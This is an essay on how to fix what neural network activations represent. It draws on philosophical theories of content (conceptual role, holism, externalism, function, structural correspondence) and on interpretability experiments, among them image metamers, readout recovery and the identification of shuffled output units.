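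These results are compatible with the theorem about language models. The theorem rules out exact equality, whereas the metamers only had to match approximately. It also covers a finite set of prompts, while Feather and colleagues could search images that no camera would produce. If two inputs give exactly the same activations at one stage of a feedforward network, no later stage can separate them. Later stages could separate inputs that match only approximately, but these metamers still matched at every later stage, including the label.

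The search method also affects which images turn up. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but reports natural-looking ones when the search must match several networks at once. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a different search method and finds late-layer equivalents that other networks recognise far more often than metamers, even though these equivalents are further from the original image. The noise-like images may therefore be only a small part of what a network treats as equivalent.

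### Counting only exact mergers

With the quotient account, we can look for exact mergers in networks of ReLU units. For a given input, Beshkov uses linear programming to check whether another region of the input space contains a point with exactly the same activations. He then uses homology, which counts connected pieces, loops and cavities, to study how these mergers change the shape of the data. For example, a line segment has no loops, but if a layer sends both ends of the segment to the same point, the result is a circle, which has one loop.

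Let M be the space of inputs, and let M/O be that space after we glue together the points from different linear regions that have the same activations. Beshkov proves that

Hₖ(Φ(M)) ≅ Hₖ(M/O)

where k is 0 for pieces, 1 for loops and 2 for cavities. In other words, the activations have the same pieces, loops and cavities as the glued inputs. This requires the part of M in each linear region to be convex, so that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

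The more common method, persistent homology, estimates shape from the distances between activations. In one of Beshkov's examples, it finds a loop because the two ends of a curve come close, even though the network never merges them. Naitzat and colleagues used distances in 2020 and reported that the first few layers of a network quickly simplify the shape of toy datasets. Beshkov reran their analysis on smaller samples, counted only exact mergers, and found that the shape changed much more gradually from layer to layer.

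Training can increase the number of exact mergers. Beshkov trained small networks to classify points on nested spheres and found more merged regions after training for two- and three-dimensional spheres, although these regions took up less volume. The method requires too much computation for large networks. It also searches only regions that contain data, so it can miss mergers elsewhere, and it may count a merger with a point that no real input would occupy.

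### Representation as readout

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, define representation by the information that someone can recover from the activations. They choose a readout, which is a function π from activations to whatever we want to know, and say that the activations h represent s if π(h) = s. The representations of s are then all the activations with that readout:

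{ h : π(h) = s }

This set is an equivalence class of activation states. The definition also allows for error. If someone sees a rope but reports a snake, and we use the report as our readout, then the person's brain activity represents a snake and misrepresents the rope.

Onoo and colleagues added noise to a network's activations, then tried to recover the original input by searching for the input whose activations best matched the noisy ones. In the lower layers of VGG19, an image classifier, the recovered image could correlate above 0.9 with the original even when the noisy activations correlated only 0.3 with the original ones. At similar noise levels, the method recovered nearly perfect text from the lower layers of the language models BERT and OPT-350m. It did much worse with GPT-2, although still better than chance. Onoo and colleagues suggest that this robustness comes from redundancy,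 since the inputs occupy only a small part of a high-dimensional space. Noise can therefore move a state a long way, and the state can still be closest to the activations of the original input.

Metamers show that many inputs can produce nearly the same state, and in these experiments the same input could be recovered from many states. But what a state represents depends on the readout. The activations for a photograph of a dog represent the whole photograph if the readout recovers the input, but only "dog" if the readout is the network's final label. Onoo and colleagues chose input recovery because it assumes little about where the information is. That is sensible for finding out what a state preserves, but it doesn't help us decide which short summary to use.

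### Who chooses the summary?

If a language model's state identifies the prompt, each equivalence class contains one prompt, and the state is no more of a summary than the prompt itself. Any shorter summary then comes from a function that a researcher applies to the state, and the researcher has to specify and justify that function. Harding's information criterion can't be used to choose the function, because a state that identifies the prompt contains full information about all of its properties. We could make the criterion stricter by limiting the probes, but then we would have to justify the limits.

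The later layers may determine which differences are discarded, as in the earlier test on H1 and H2, which merged two states if the difference between them had no effect later on.

The exact version of this test never merges two prompts in a language model. Any two prompts still have different activations at the end of the network, by the theorem, so every difference between them has some effect. The same problem appears in the example network if K3 computes ReLU(H1 + 1.001·H2) instead of ReLU(H1 + H2). The network still answers all 16 inputs correctly. But when only the second pair matches, Y is now 0.01 if the first pair is a square followed by a circle, and 0.00901 if it is a circle followed by a square. The order of the shapes affects a later activation, so the test gives three classes where B1 has two.

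We can get B1 back by ignoring changes in Y that don't change the answer. This is reasonable here because any positive Y means "no". A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and these probabilities have no such threshold. We could look only at the most likely token, but this would merge all prompts whose most likely next token is "the". We could instead ignore small differences in the probabilities, but we would have to decide what counts as small, and the rule may not produce equivalence classes. If the limit is 1 percentage point, a state that gives "the" a 50% chance is close enough to one that gives it 50.8%, and that state is close enough to one that gives it 51.6%, but the first and third differ by more than the limit.

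Nina's approach of looking at what each later component uses works a little better. A component that reads only a few directions in activation space is unaffected by changes orthogonal to them, so it merges some states exactly. But it may not merge any two prompts, because even one continuous number can have a different value for every prompt. The researcher also has to choose the component.

Even if the later layers determine a set of classes, those classes may not be the ones we want. The late stages of Feather and colleagues' image networks respond in almost the same way to a photograph of a dog and a patch of noise, so a summary based on those stages would put both in the same class. As with the misrepresented pair of shapes, this is a mistake only if the class stands for "dog", and the later layers can't determine whether it does.

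## What fixes the meaning of a summary?

The later layers of a network can put inputs into the same class, but they can't determine what the class stands for. A value with no connections at all is the most ambiguous. The bit string 01000001 could equally be the number 65, the letter A in ASCII, or a record of which of eight people came to a meeting. If we know that the string comes from a text file, we can read it, but then we are relying on where it came from and which program will open it. B2 is only one digit long, so on its own it could record the answer to any question with two possible answers.

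### Relabelling the example circuit

In the example circuit, C only checks whether B1 and B2 agree, so flipping both values leaves its answers unchanged. This means we can't infer from how C uses them which value means "same". We can infer that B1 and B2 must use the same code, because flipping only one would reverse every answer.

We might look at the earlier wiring instead. B1 is 1 when A1 and A2 have the same value. But two inputs with the same value stand for the same shape only if both use 1 for a square. If somebody installed the sensor for A2 the wrong way round, so that it sent 1 for a circle, B1 would be 1 when the shapes differ. Here is what the values mean if we reverse different sensors:

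| Reversed sensors | B1 = 1 | B2 = 1 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Both match or both differ |
| A1 and A2 | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Both match or both differ |
| A2 and A4 | First pair differs | Second pair differs | Both match or both differ |
| A2 only | First pair differs | Second pair matches | Exactly one pair matches |

With A2 and A4 reversed, the gates are unchanged and the circuit still answers every question correctly, but B1 and B2 mean the opposite of what they did before. There are 16 ways to choose which sensors to reverse. C keeps its usual meaning in eight of them, and in four of those, 1 means "different" in both B1 and B2. So even if we know what the output means, we still need to know whether A1 and A2 use the same code to tell what B1 and B2 mean.

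We can't tell B1 from B2 by the wiring and gate types together either, because exchanging A1 with A3, A2 with A4 and B1 with B2 gives exactly the same circuit. This exchange is one of 128 ways to rename the parts and relabel their values that leave every gate unchanged. Something outside the circuit, such as a camera pointed at the left half of a screen, makes B1 about the first pair.

### Causal role

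Many philosophers think a representation gets its content from its place in a larger system. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block (1986) defends a version of this view called conceptual role semantics. The conceptual role of an expression is the part it plays in reasoning and deliberation, and in connecting sensory input to behavior.

Block's example is an arrow in a system's internal language that means "if … then". Suppose the system has stored "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". If it then stores "Felix is a cat", it tends to add "Felix is an animal". If it stores "Felix is not an animal", it tends to add "Felix is not a cat". If it needs to find out whether Felix is an animal, it starts looking for "Felix is a cat". Any symbol with these effects means "if … then", whatever it looks like. Block (1998) explains in *Semantics, conceptual role* that the role also includes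 effects a state would have had under other conditions, and leaves out effects unrelated to meaning, such as happy thoughts improving someone's immunity. In a network, researchers can intervene to find out what effects a state would have under those other conditions.

The theory works well for a word like "if", because there is no object in the world to connect it to. B2 seems similar, since it depends on a relation between two shapes and not on either shape alone. Geiger and colleagues say that B2 represents sameness because of its place in the circuit, together with the contents of the inputs and outputs. They assume these contents and deliberately set aside where the contents come from. The reversed sensors show that a lot depends on this assumption.

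The same difficulty arises for words. Block points out that if we count only the inferences that define "cat", such as the one from "cat" to "animal", then "cat" has the same role as "dog". B1 and B2 have the same role in the circuit for the same reason. Block's solution is to divide meaning into two factors, a conceptual role that stops at the skin and a relation between the expression and things in the world. The philosopher Gilbert Harman prefers a single role that extends into the world, so that a concept is the concept of red partly because it is involved in seeing red things. Block suspects that the two versions don't really differ once Harman's covers every case that a theory of reference must cover. In both versions, the cameras distinguish B1 from B2.

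Fodor and Lepore, two critics of such theories, ask what holds the two factors together. Why couldn't an expression have the conceptual role of "water" and refer to the number four? This objection is serious for words, but less so for B1. If we know which shapes the values of A1 and A2 stand for, the gate determines which pairs of shapes make B1 equal to 1, so the connection between B1's role and what it tracks is not arbitrary. But this doesn't explain how A1 and A2 got their contents, because no earlier part of the circuit feeds into them.

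For a causal role theorist, a summary can omit most of the detail inside a vehicle. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) of H1 and H2 have the same effects on the answer, so a summary may merge them. But B1's role includes the paths from A1 and A2 and the path to C, so we can't say what B1 means without describing them.

### Holism and the charge of instability

If role determines content, we have to decide how much of the role counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) sets out an argument that all of it does. Some of the inferences we make with a word must be part of its meaning, and nobody has found a principled way to separate those from the rest, so all of them must be. These inferences also connect each word to every other. "Squirrel" is connected to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". According to meaning holism, changing the meaning of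 any one word therefore changes the meanings of all the others.

The second step is the controversial one. Molecularists think only a small set of inferences determines a word's meaning, but they need a version of the distinction between truths of definition and truths of fact. Quine attacked that distinction in 1951, and several philosophers have since tried to rebuild it. A similar distinction would be hard to draw in a network where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, because a unit's role then involves nearly everything before and after it.

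If we replace the gate for B2 with an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, B2 detects two squares. B1 is unchanged and is still 1 exactly when the first pair matches. But C now compares B1 with something else, so a holist has to make the implausible claim that B1's meaning has changed too.

Fodor and Lepore argue that holism makes meaning unstable. If all of my beliefs help determine what I mean by "dog", then two people mean the same thing by it only if they share every belief. They can't disagree about whether dogs are good pets, because they would then mean different things by "dog". General claims in psychology also fail, because they require many people to have the same belief. One such claim is that thirsty people who believe there is a glass of water in front of them will usually try to drink it.

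The consequences for networks would be just as bad. A training step usually changes a large share of the weights, so each step would change the meaning of every part. Two networks that started from different random weights would have no contents in common, so a researcher who found a dog detector in one could never find one in the other. The same objection applies to the features that researchers extract with sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into many separate components) if the meaning of each feature depends on all the rest.

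One reply is that meanings only have to be similar. Block guesses that a scientific theory of meaning will replace "same" and "different" with degrees of similarity along many dimensions, much as decision theory replaced believing and not believing with degrees of belief. Fodor and Lepore object that this assumes what it is supposed to explain. Two people may seem to mean similar things by "cat" because they both believe that cats make good pets, but they share this belief only if they mean the same thing by "pet". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people's beliefs may not be similar. Someone who grew up in Omaha and someone who has never been there may share almost no associations with the name.

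### Similarity without shared parts

Paul Churchland tried to answer this objection in 1998 by comparing the geometry of networks' activations rather than lists of beliefs. The comparison needs only the distances between activations within each network. In the example network, each arrangement of the first pair gives a point (H1, H2), and we can compare the distances between these points with the distances between the values of B1:

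| Arrangements compared | Distance in H1 and H2 | Distance in B1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two circles and two squares | 0 | 0 |
| A matching pair and a mixed pair | 1 | 1 |
| Circle then square, and square then circle | 1.41 | 0 |

Swapping H1 with H2 doesn't change any of these distances, and adding a copy of each unit multiplies them all by the same factor. We can therefore compare two networks without matching the units of one to the units of the other. Neuroscientists face the same matching problem when they compare a brain with a computer model, and Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, used distances to avoid it. As *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains, a table of distances leaves out the roles of individual neurons, so researchers can compare it directly between animals or between a brain and a model.

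Laakso and Cottrell tested the idea in 2000 by training small networks to classify colours. The networks received the colours in different codes and had different numbers of hidden units, but many ended up with similar distances between colours.

This is a good reply to Fodor and Lepore's objection, because it measures similarity without assuming that any two units have the same content. But it does assume that both networks have received the same inputs. We compare the distance between one network's activations for two circles and for two squares with the distance between the other network's activations for the same two arrangements. If we didn't know which input produced which activation, B1 would give us only two groups of points, and we couldn't tell which group came from matching pairs. Objects in the world therefore partly replace shared beliefs as the basis for comparison. Block could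 accept this, but a strict holist who wanted content to depend only on connections inside the system couldn't.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that similar distances can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusions about mechanism, and that this may explain contradictory findings about how closely image networks resemble primate visual systems. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes a literature full of competing ways to quantify similarity. In *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) study topology instead of exact distances, because a good description of a brain region should ignore differences between individual brains that don't affect the computation.

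Even if we agreed on a measure, we would have to decide how much similarity is enough. The resulting rule may not sort networks into groups that share a content, and the same problem arises with small differences in token probabilities.

Another reply counts only the beliefs relevant in a particular context. The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami argues that two people may have very different beliefs about sugar, but when one offers the other sugar for coffee, only its sweetness and a few other properties matter, and they agree about those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this works less well for disagreements, because the disputed belief is usually relevant. For networks, the natural context is a task, and Harding's criteria already apply to a network performing one.

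On the strict version of holism, leaving out any connection changes what the summary means, so only a description of the whole network would do. On the weaker version, where similarity or context is enough, we can leave out connections that make little difference to the task, but somebody has to decide how small a difference we can ignore.

### The environment and the training history

Externalists think that content depends on things outside the system. We can make the best case for this view by copying the example network onto two machines. In one, all four sensors send 1 for a square. In the other, the sensors for X2 and X4 send 1 for a circle. The machines have the same weights, go through the same states when their sensors send the same numbers, and always answer correctly. But equal activations in H1 and H2 mean "same" in one machine and "different" in the other, and we couldn't discover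 this by measuring the weights or activations.

Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about people. He imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" has a different chemical composition. A person on Earth and a physical duplicate on the other planet refer to different substances when they say "water", although nothing in their heads explains the difference.

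Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, develop an externalist theory for AI. In their example, a bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes that number an assessment of her credit. The bank shows her the network's ten layers and roughly 150,000 connections, but these don't answer her question. A more promising answer is that SmartCredit learned from millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, and training adjusted its weights to match those scores. With different training data, the same initial program might have learned to predict political affiliation or favourite films.

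Cappelen and Dever start from this causal history to explain how SmartCredit's outputs can be about risk. They also argue that existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human beings and need adjusting before we can apply them to AI.

History is easier to use to explain what SmartCredit's output means than what its hidden units mean. The assessors supplied a score for every case, but nobody supplied a correct value for the hidden neuron that produced 13,483 for Lucie. When she asks what that number means, the bank at first tells her that it means nothing by itself. An externalist can still give it a content by combining the histories of the inputs and outputs with the neuron's causal role, as we did for B1.

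A common objection is that external content doesn't help to explain behaviour. Block imagines that he and his duplicate on Putnam's planet are standing by a swimming pool with their trousers on fire, and both jump in. If their thoughts about "water" have nothing in common, we need two explanations for what looks like the same action. Similarly, one explanation covers how both of our machines turn four numbers into an answer. I think the objection shows that there are two things to explain, how a machine gets its answer and why it is right about the shapes, and the sensors still matter for the second.

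Error causes more trouble for the view that a unit represents whatever causes it to respond. Suppose a unit responds to photographs of dogs and also to some patches of noise, as some units in image networks do. On this view, the unit represents "dog or noise of this kind" and is never wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Some have tried to solve it by counting only causes under ideal conditions, and Dretske counted only causes during learning. Fodor suggested that the noise activates the unit only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still activate it if the noise didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds none of these solutions convincing. Fodor's does suggest an experiment, in which we retrain a network until dogs no longer activate the unit and see whether the noise still does.

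*Interpretational Semantics* raises a different problem for theories that define representation by covariation with the world. People who study the mind as a computer want to use representations to explain this covariation. For example, B1 covaries with whether the first pair matches because A1 and A2 represent the shapes and the gate compares them. If representing were just covarying, this explanation would be circular.

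A pure externalist could accept a very short summary. If B1's content comes from its link to the first pair of shapes, we can leave out everything between them, as long as we record the link and, where it matters, the training data. We would learn from this label what B1 is about, but very little about how the network works.

### Function and success

Function-based theories try to explain error by giving each representation a function. A heart that fails to pump blood is still a heart, because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping. In Dretske's later theory, an internal state acquires the function of indicating something when learning puts it in control of behaviour because it indicates that thing. Millikan looks at whatever uses the state, which she calls its consumer, and asks what has to be true of the world for the consumer to succeed in the way that explains why selection preserved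 the state. Shea bases content on the relations that a system exploits to perform its tasks. In all of these theories, a state can occur when it shouldn't. If training reinforced a unit's response to dogs because that response helped the network label dogs correctly, the unit malfunctions when it responds to noise.

However, several descriptions of what a state represents may fit the same successes. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, and this behaviour survived because most of those things were flies. The state that triggers a snap might represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing, since a successful snap caught something that was all three.

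The equality task has the same problem. A pair of circles has no squares, a pair of squares has two, and a mixed pair has one. So B1 is 1 exactly when the first pair has an even number of squares, and C is 1 exactly when the four shapes together include an even number of squares. If we trained a network on all 16 inputs, we would reward it for counting squares just as much as for comparing shapes. Looking at the training data again would not help us choose between the two descriptions, because they agree on every example.

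We could try a new shape, such as a triangle. A circle and a triangle differ, but together they contain zero squares, which is an even number. If we code the triangle as 2, the example network gives the correct answer for all 81 combinations of the three shapes. H1 and H2 are unequal for a circle and a triangle, as they should be if equality between them means "same". A network that counted squares would get some of the combinations wrong.

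Geiger and colleagues make the same point about children. If a child has mastered the task with shapes and faces, and knows up from down, but fails with pairs of arrows, the child has at most a representation of sameness within a limited domain. They also think it sensible to follow Shea's earlier suggestion to attribute representations only where these play a pivotal part in how a system generalises, at least if we want to predict what it will do with new inputs.

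This is a good way to choose between rival readings, but it relies on what the network would do now as well as on its history. The training data didn't include triangles, so they can't have influenced what training rewarded. The test also rules out only readings that differ on the new inputs. If we had coded the triangle as 0, like the circle, the network would have treated the two as the same shape. The content could still be "these two inputs have the same code", and only the sensors connect the codes with shapes.

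Training also rewards the network's outputs, not its individual parts. A part could respond to a strange mixture of inputs and still be useful because other parts correct for it. The learning rule adjusts each weight according to that weight's effect on the error, but it calculates this effect with all the other weights held at their current values. So it may be possible to say what the whole network is for but not what one unit is for. The example network was never trained, so any function it has must come from what Geiger and colleagues intended when they chose its weights.

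On a function-based theory, a summary may leave out any difference that never affected success at the task. The order of the shapes in a mixed pair is one such difference. But the summary needs to come with a description of the task and, for Millikan, of the consumer, because B1 has no function if nothing uses it.

### Structural correspondence and Newman's objection

A map represents a city partly because the distances between points on the map correspond to distances between places. Structural correspondence theories likewise explain internal representations by a match between relations inside the system and relations outside it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* recommends these theories as a source of new methods for identifying content, and reports that philosophers have applied them to large language models and earlier networks. The theories are attractive because a map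 lets someone measure a route without walking it, and a system with the right internal relations could similarly solve problems about the world by working on its own states. A match can also give many vehicles their contents at once, without a separate causal link for each.

The strictest kind of match is an isomorphism, which pairs each vehicle with a different content and preserves the relations between them. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, originally proposed a slightly weaker form of isomorphism but now prefers homomorphism, which preserves the relations but lets several vehicles share a content. This matters for summaries because an isomorphism would require (1, 0) and (0, 1) to have different contents, whereas a homomorphism allows both to mean "different".

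Mallory also argues that a relation between vehicles represents something only if the system has operations that exploit it. In a language model, attention heads calculate how closely vectors match, so the relations between those vectors affect what the model computes next. A recurrent network that compresses everything into one hidden state has no operation for comparing the vectors of different words. The example network never uses the distance of 1.41 between the two mixed arrangements, so by Mallory's condition this distance doesn't represent anything and B1 may drop it.

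The best-known objection to relying on structure comes from the mathematician Max Newman, who was responding in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's suggestion that we know only the structure of the physical world and not its intrinsic character. Newman pointed out that any collection of things has any structure we like, as long as there are enough of them. If we have a map with five dots and any five objects, such as a spoon, a river and three people, we can assign a different dot to each object and define a relation that holds between two objects whenever their dots are close together. The map then matches the objects perfectly. If a match only requires that some relation has the right structure, we learn nothing from it except how many objects there are.

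A similar problem arises in the philosophy of computation. Geiger and colleagues describe Putnam and Searle's argument that almost any physical system carries out almost any computation if any mapping between states is allowed. Chalmers responded by requiring the system to have parts whose causal relations match those of the computation.

A structural theorist can similarly restrict which relations count. Mallory's condition restricts the relations inside the system to those that its operations exploit. We also need to restrict the relations outside, perhaps to ones that we can specify without mentioning the map, such as being close together or having the same shape. The relation I defined for the spoon and the politicians fails this test. Some philosophers go further and count only natural relations, but it is hard to say what makes a relation natural. A causal theorist could instead use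 cameras or training data to connect a few of the vehicles to the world, and let the structure determine what the others represent.

Restricting the relations answers Newman's objection, but a symmetrical structure can still match the world in more than one way. The example circuit has 128 symmetries even though we have specified every gate. It is an unusually hard case because XNOR gates treat 0 and 1 so evenly. If we replace the last gate with an AND gate, the circuit instead computes whether both pairs match. Flipping both B1 and B2 now changes some of the answers, and the number of symmetries falls to 32. If we also know that C = 1 means "both pairs match", then B1 = 1 has to mean that the first pair matches. We still can't tell B1 from B2 without looking outside the circuit.

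More varied inputs can also help. Three shapes make nine possible pairs, three that match and six that don't. B1 is 1 for only three of the nine, so we can no longer make 1 mean "different" by reversing the code for A2. We could still shuffle the code so that 1 means "the second shape is the next one in the cycle circle, square, triangle". So for a structural theorist, a summary can leave out which units carry a value, but it has to keep enough relations to rule out rival readings like this one. Researchers can test how many relations this takes in a trained network by trying to decode meanings from structure alone.

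## How much of the network's structure does it take?

In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and shuffled their output units. He then tried to work out which digit each unit stood for from the weights alone.

He defines the ambiguity of a representation R as H(I|R), the uncertainty that remains about its interpretation I. If a unit is equally likely to stand for any of ten digits, its ambiguity is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If its content is determinate, the ambiguity is zero.

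### Identifying shuffled units

The networks had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, two hidden layers of 50 units each, and ten output units. Lässig trained 1,000 networks in the standard way, trained another 1,000 with dropout, which switches off a random 20% of the hidden units at each training step, and left a further 1,000 untrained as a control. The two trained groups classified digits about equally well.

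Each output unit has 50 incoming weights, which form a vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Lässig calculated it for every pair of output units and put the results in a ten-by-ten table, called a similarity matrix. Reordering the units changes where the similarities appear in the table but not their values.

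He averaged the matrices of five networks whose units he had left in order, and used the result as a reference. For each of ten test networks he then tried all 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders of the units and kept the one whose matrix was closest to the reference. He also trained a decoder, a small transformer, on the matrices of 800 networks and tested it on 200 others. The table gives the share of units that each method identified correctly, where guessing would get 10%:

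| Training of the network | Matching all orders | Learned decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 100% | 75% |
| Standard | 38% | 25% |
| None | 12% | 10% |

Matching has an advantage over the decoder because it has to give every unit a different digit, so a unit that is easy to recognise narrows the options for the others.

In the dropout networks, the correct order fitted the reference much better than any other, but in the standard networks many wrong orders fitted almost as well. Lässig suggests that dropout stops a network from relying on single hidden units, so output units for similar digits have to share many inputs, which gives each digit a more distinctive position among the others.

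To turn accuracy into ambiguity, we need to know how much uncertainty remains after a guess. This depends on the pattern of the mistakes, but Fano's inequality gives the worst case. The exact accuracy for the standard networks was 38.3%, so finding out whether a guess is right provides at most 0.960 bits. The guess is wrong 61.7% of the time, and then at worst the other nine digits are equally likely, which leaves log₂ 9 = 3.170 bits:

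0.960 + 0.617 × 3.170 = 2.916 bits

Lässig's score is the share of the original uncertainty that the structure removes:

1 − 2.916 / 3.322 = 0.122

The true score could be higher. For example, if matching only confused 4 with 9, much less uncertainty would remain. The dropout networks score 1, but only ten were tested, and a method that failed on a quarter of all dropout networks would still succeed on ten in a row about 6% of the time.

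### Nine relations or forty-five

Ten units have 45 pairwise similarities, nine of which involve any given unit. When Lässig gave the decoder only the nine for the unit it had to identify, its accuracy fell substantially.

For example, the units for 4 and 9 might have very similar weights. If we have only one unit's similarities to the other nine, we can tell that it closely resembles another unit, but not whether it is the unit for 4 or 9. If we also have the similarities among the other units, we may be able to find the unit for 7 and check which of the two is more like it. But we can only find the unit for 7 by its own similarities to the rest, so we soon need most of the matrix.

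Lässig also tried matching with fewer output units from the dropout networks. Two units have only one similarity between them, which stays the same if we swap them, so accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. With all ten units it was 100%. He reports that accuracy relative to chance rose at every step from two units to ten. Some of that rise is automatic, because a perfect score is twice chance for two units and ten times chance for ten.

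In another experiment, the decoder had to predict how far an input unit's pixel was from the centre of the image, using the similarities among the input units' outgoing weights. R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, was 0.844 for standard networks, 0.695 for dropout networks and about zero for untrained ones. The full matrix again worked much better than a single unit's own similarities. Lässig has no explanation for why dropout helped with digits but hurt here.

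Distance from the centre is only part of a pixel's position, since it doesn't distinguish left from right or top from bottom. Some of the success may also arise because the digits sit in the middle of the image, which leaves the outermost pixels almost always blank. If a blank pixel counts as 0, training never changes the weights that lead out of it, and a decoder could recognise an outer pixel because its weights are still random.

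The ambiguity score for this experiment, 0.654, is also hard to compare with the scores for digits. By Lässig's formula, the structure removes at least 1.34 bits of uncertainty about the distance, but the total uncertainty about a continuous quantity depends on the units. Lässig chose units in which the distances have a standard deviation of 1. In pixels, the score would be about 0.33.

### Where the labels come from

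The reference matrix comes from networks whose labels Lässig already knew. If someone had swapped the labels 3 and 8 in all five networks, matching would work as well as before, but it would label every 3 as an 8. So the similarity matrix shows which unit in one network corresponds to which unit in another, and the labels connect those units to digits, much as the sensors connected the codes in the example circuit to shapes.

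Lässig replies that his methods discover structure that is already there, whereas the rules for reading an image file impose a convention. In support, he matched networks with three different arrangements of hidden layers and still identified most units. A decoder also distinguished networks trained on digits from those trained on pictures of clothing, with 99.8% accuracy for dropout networks and 84.3% for standard ones. He accepts that he has measured H(I|R, C), where the context C includes the dataset, the kind of network and what is being decoded. He hopes that a decoder trained on many kinds of networks could do without C. Such a decoder might infer the context, but somebody would still have to label the networks used to train it.

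How much this matters depends on the purpose. Lässig is interested in consciousness. According to one theory, brain states alone determine what we experience. He argues that if this is true, those states must be unambiguous, so the state of seeing a red square can't also be the state of seeing a green triangle. He doesn't claim that his networks are conscious. We'd expect perfect matching whether structure fixed content completely or only fixed which units correspond, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Relying on C does less harm in interpretability research, because researchers usually know what a network learned from and can run it on new inputs.

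### The same function with different cosines

Cosine similarities can also change while the network's behaviour stays the same. For example, two output units that receive input from the same two hidden ReLU units might have weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0. If we double the second hidden unit's incoming weights and bias (a constant added to the unit's sum), its activation doubles for every input, because doubling a number before applying ReLU doubles the result. If we also halve its outgoing weights, the outputs are unchanged, but the weight vectors become (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), whose cosine similarity is 0.6. Hidden activations of (3, 1), for example, become (3, 2), and the outputs are still 4 and 2.

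The output weights are now (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and their cosine is

(1 − 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.6

We could have chosen any other positive factor:

| Factor for the second hidden unit | Output weights | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1, 2) and (1, −2) | −0.6 |
| 1 | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) | 0.6 |
| 10 | (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) | 0.98 |

Somebody could therefore rescale the hidden units of one of Lässig's dropout networks until matching failed, and the network would still classify every image as before. If what a unit represents depends only on what the network computes, then these cosines can't determine it. They can still be good evidence of what a unit represents in unaltered networks, because the training procedure seems to produce similar scales each time.

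We could remove this freedom by working forward from the first hidden layer and rescaling each unit so that its incoming weight vector has length 1, but that means choosing which features of the weights to ignore.

### Which changes of coordinates to ignore

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that every claim about a representation depends on a decision of this kind. Before we can say that two networks have the same representation, or that a network represents something with a direction, we have to say which changes of coordinates count as mere changes of description. This sorts possible sets of activations into equivalence classes, as a summary does with inputs. They compare three choices, each of which ignores more than the one before:

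| Changes we ignore | What we can still talk about | What we can't |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Distances, angles, nearest neighbours | The values of single units |
| These, and rescaling everything by one factor | Angles, cosines, nearest neighbours | Distances |
| Any invertible stretching or shearing as well | The number of dimensions, which points lie on a line | Angles, cosines, nearest neighbours |

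A claim that survives more changes is stronger, but there are fewer such claims to make.

The choice isn't completely free. If a network's design allows a change that doesn't affect its function, a claim about the function can't depend on that change. Rescaling one ReLU unit is such a change, and it stretches a single axis, so it belongs in the last row of the table.

Yao and colleagues give an example from transformers. An attention head multiplies a query vector by key vectors to determine which tokens to draw on. We can transform all the keys with one matrix and compensate in the queries, so that every product stays the same while the cosines between keys change. The KeyDiff method saves memory by deleting stored keys according to those cosines, so it might delete different tokens' keys under two sets of weights that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff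 works well in practice, but they argue that cosines between keys can't explain why.

One could object that training produces a particular set of weights, and the angles are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues agree, but say that any broader claim requires showing that the angles are stable across training runs. Lässig's experiment shows this for his dropout networks, since the reference and test networks started from different random weights. His result therefore applies to networks trained in a certain way, not to every network that computes the same function.

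### Matching whole embedding spaces

Other researchers have used internal relations to match much larger sets of vectors. An embedding is a vector that a model assigns to a whole text or image, and two models usually give the same text completely different embeddings. In 2022 Moschella and colleagues proposed relative representations, which replace each embedding h(x) with its similarities to the embeddings of some chosen inputs, a₁ to aₘ, called anchors:

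r(x) = ( cos(h(x), h(a₁)), …, cos(h(x), h(aₘ)) )

Rotating the whole space or rescaling it by one factor leaves r(x) unchanged, so two models that differ only in this way produce the same list. Here an input's own relations are enough, because we know which anchor each number refers to. Lässig's decoder had no information about which units its nine similarities referred to, so it needed the rest of the matrix.

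In 2024, Huh and colleagues went further with the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. For their main evidence, they took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They listed each image's ten nearest neighbours according to an image model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a language model, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists. The overlap with the image models was greater for more capable language models.

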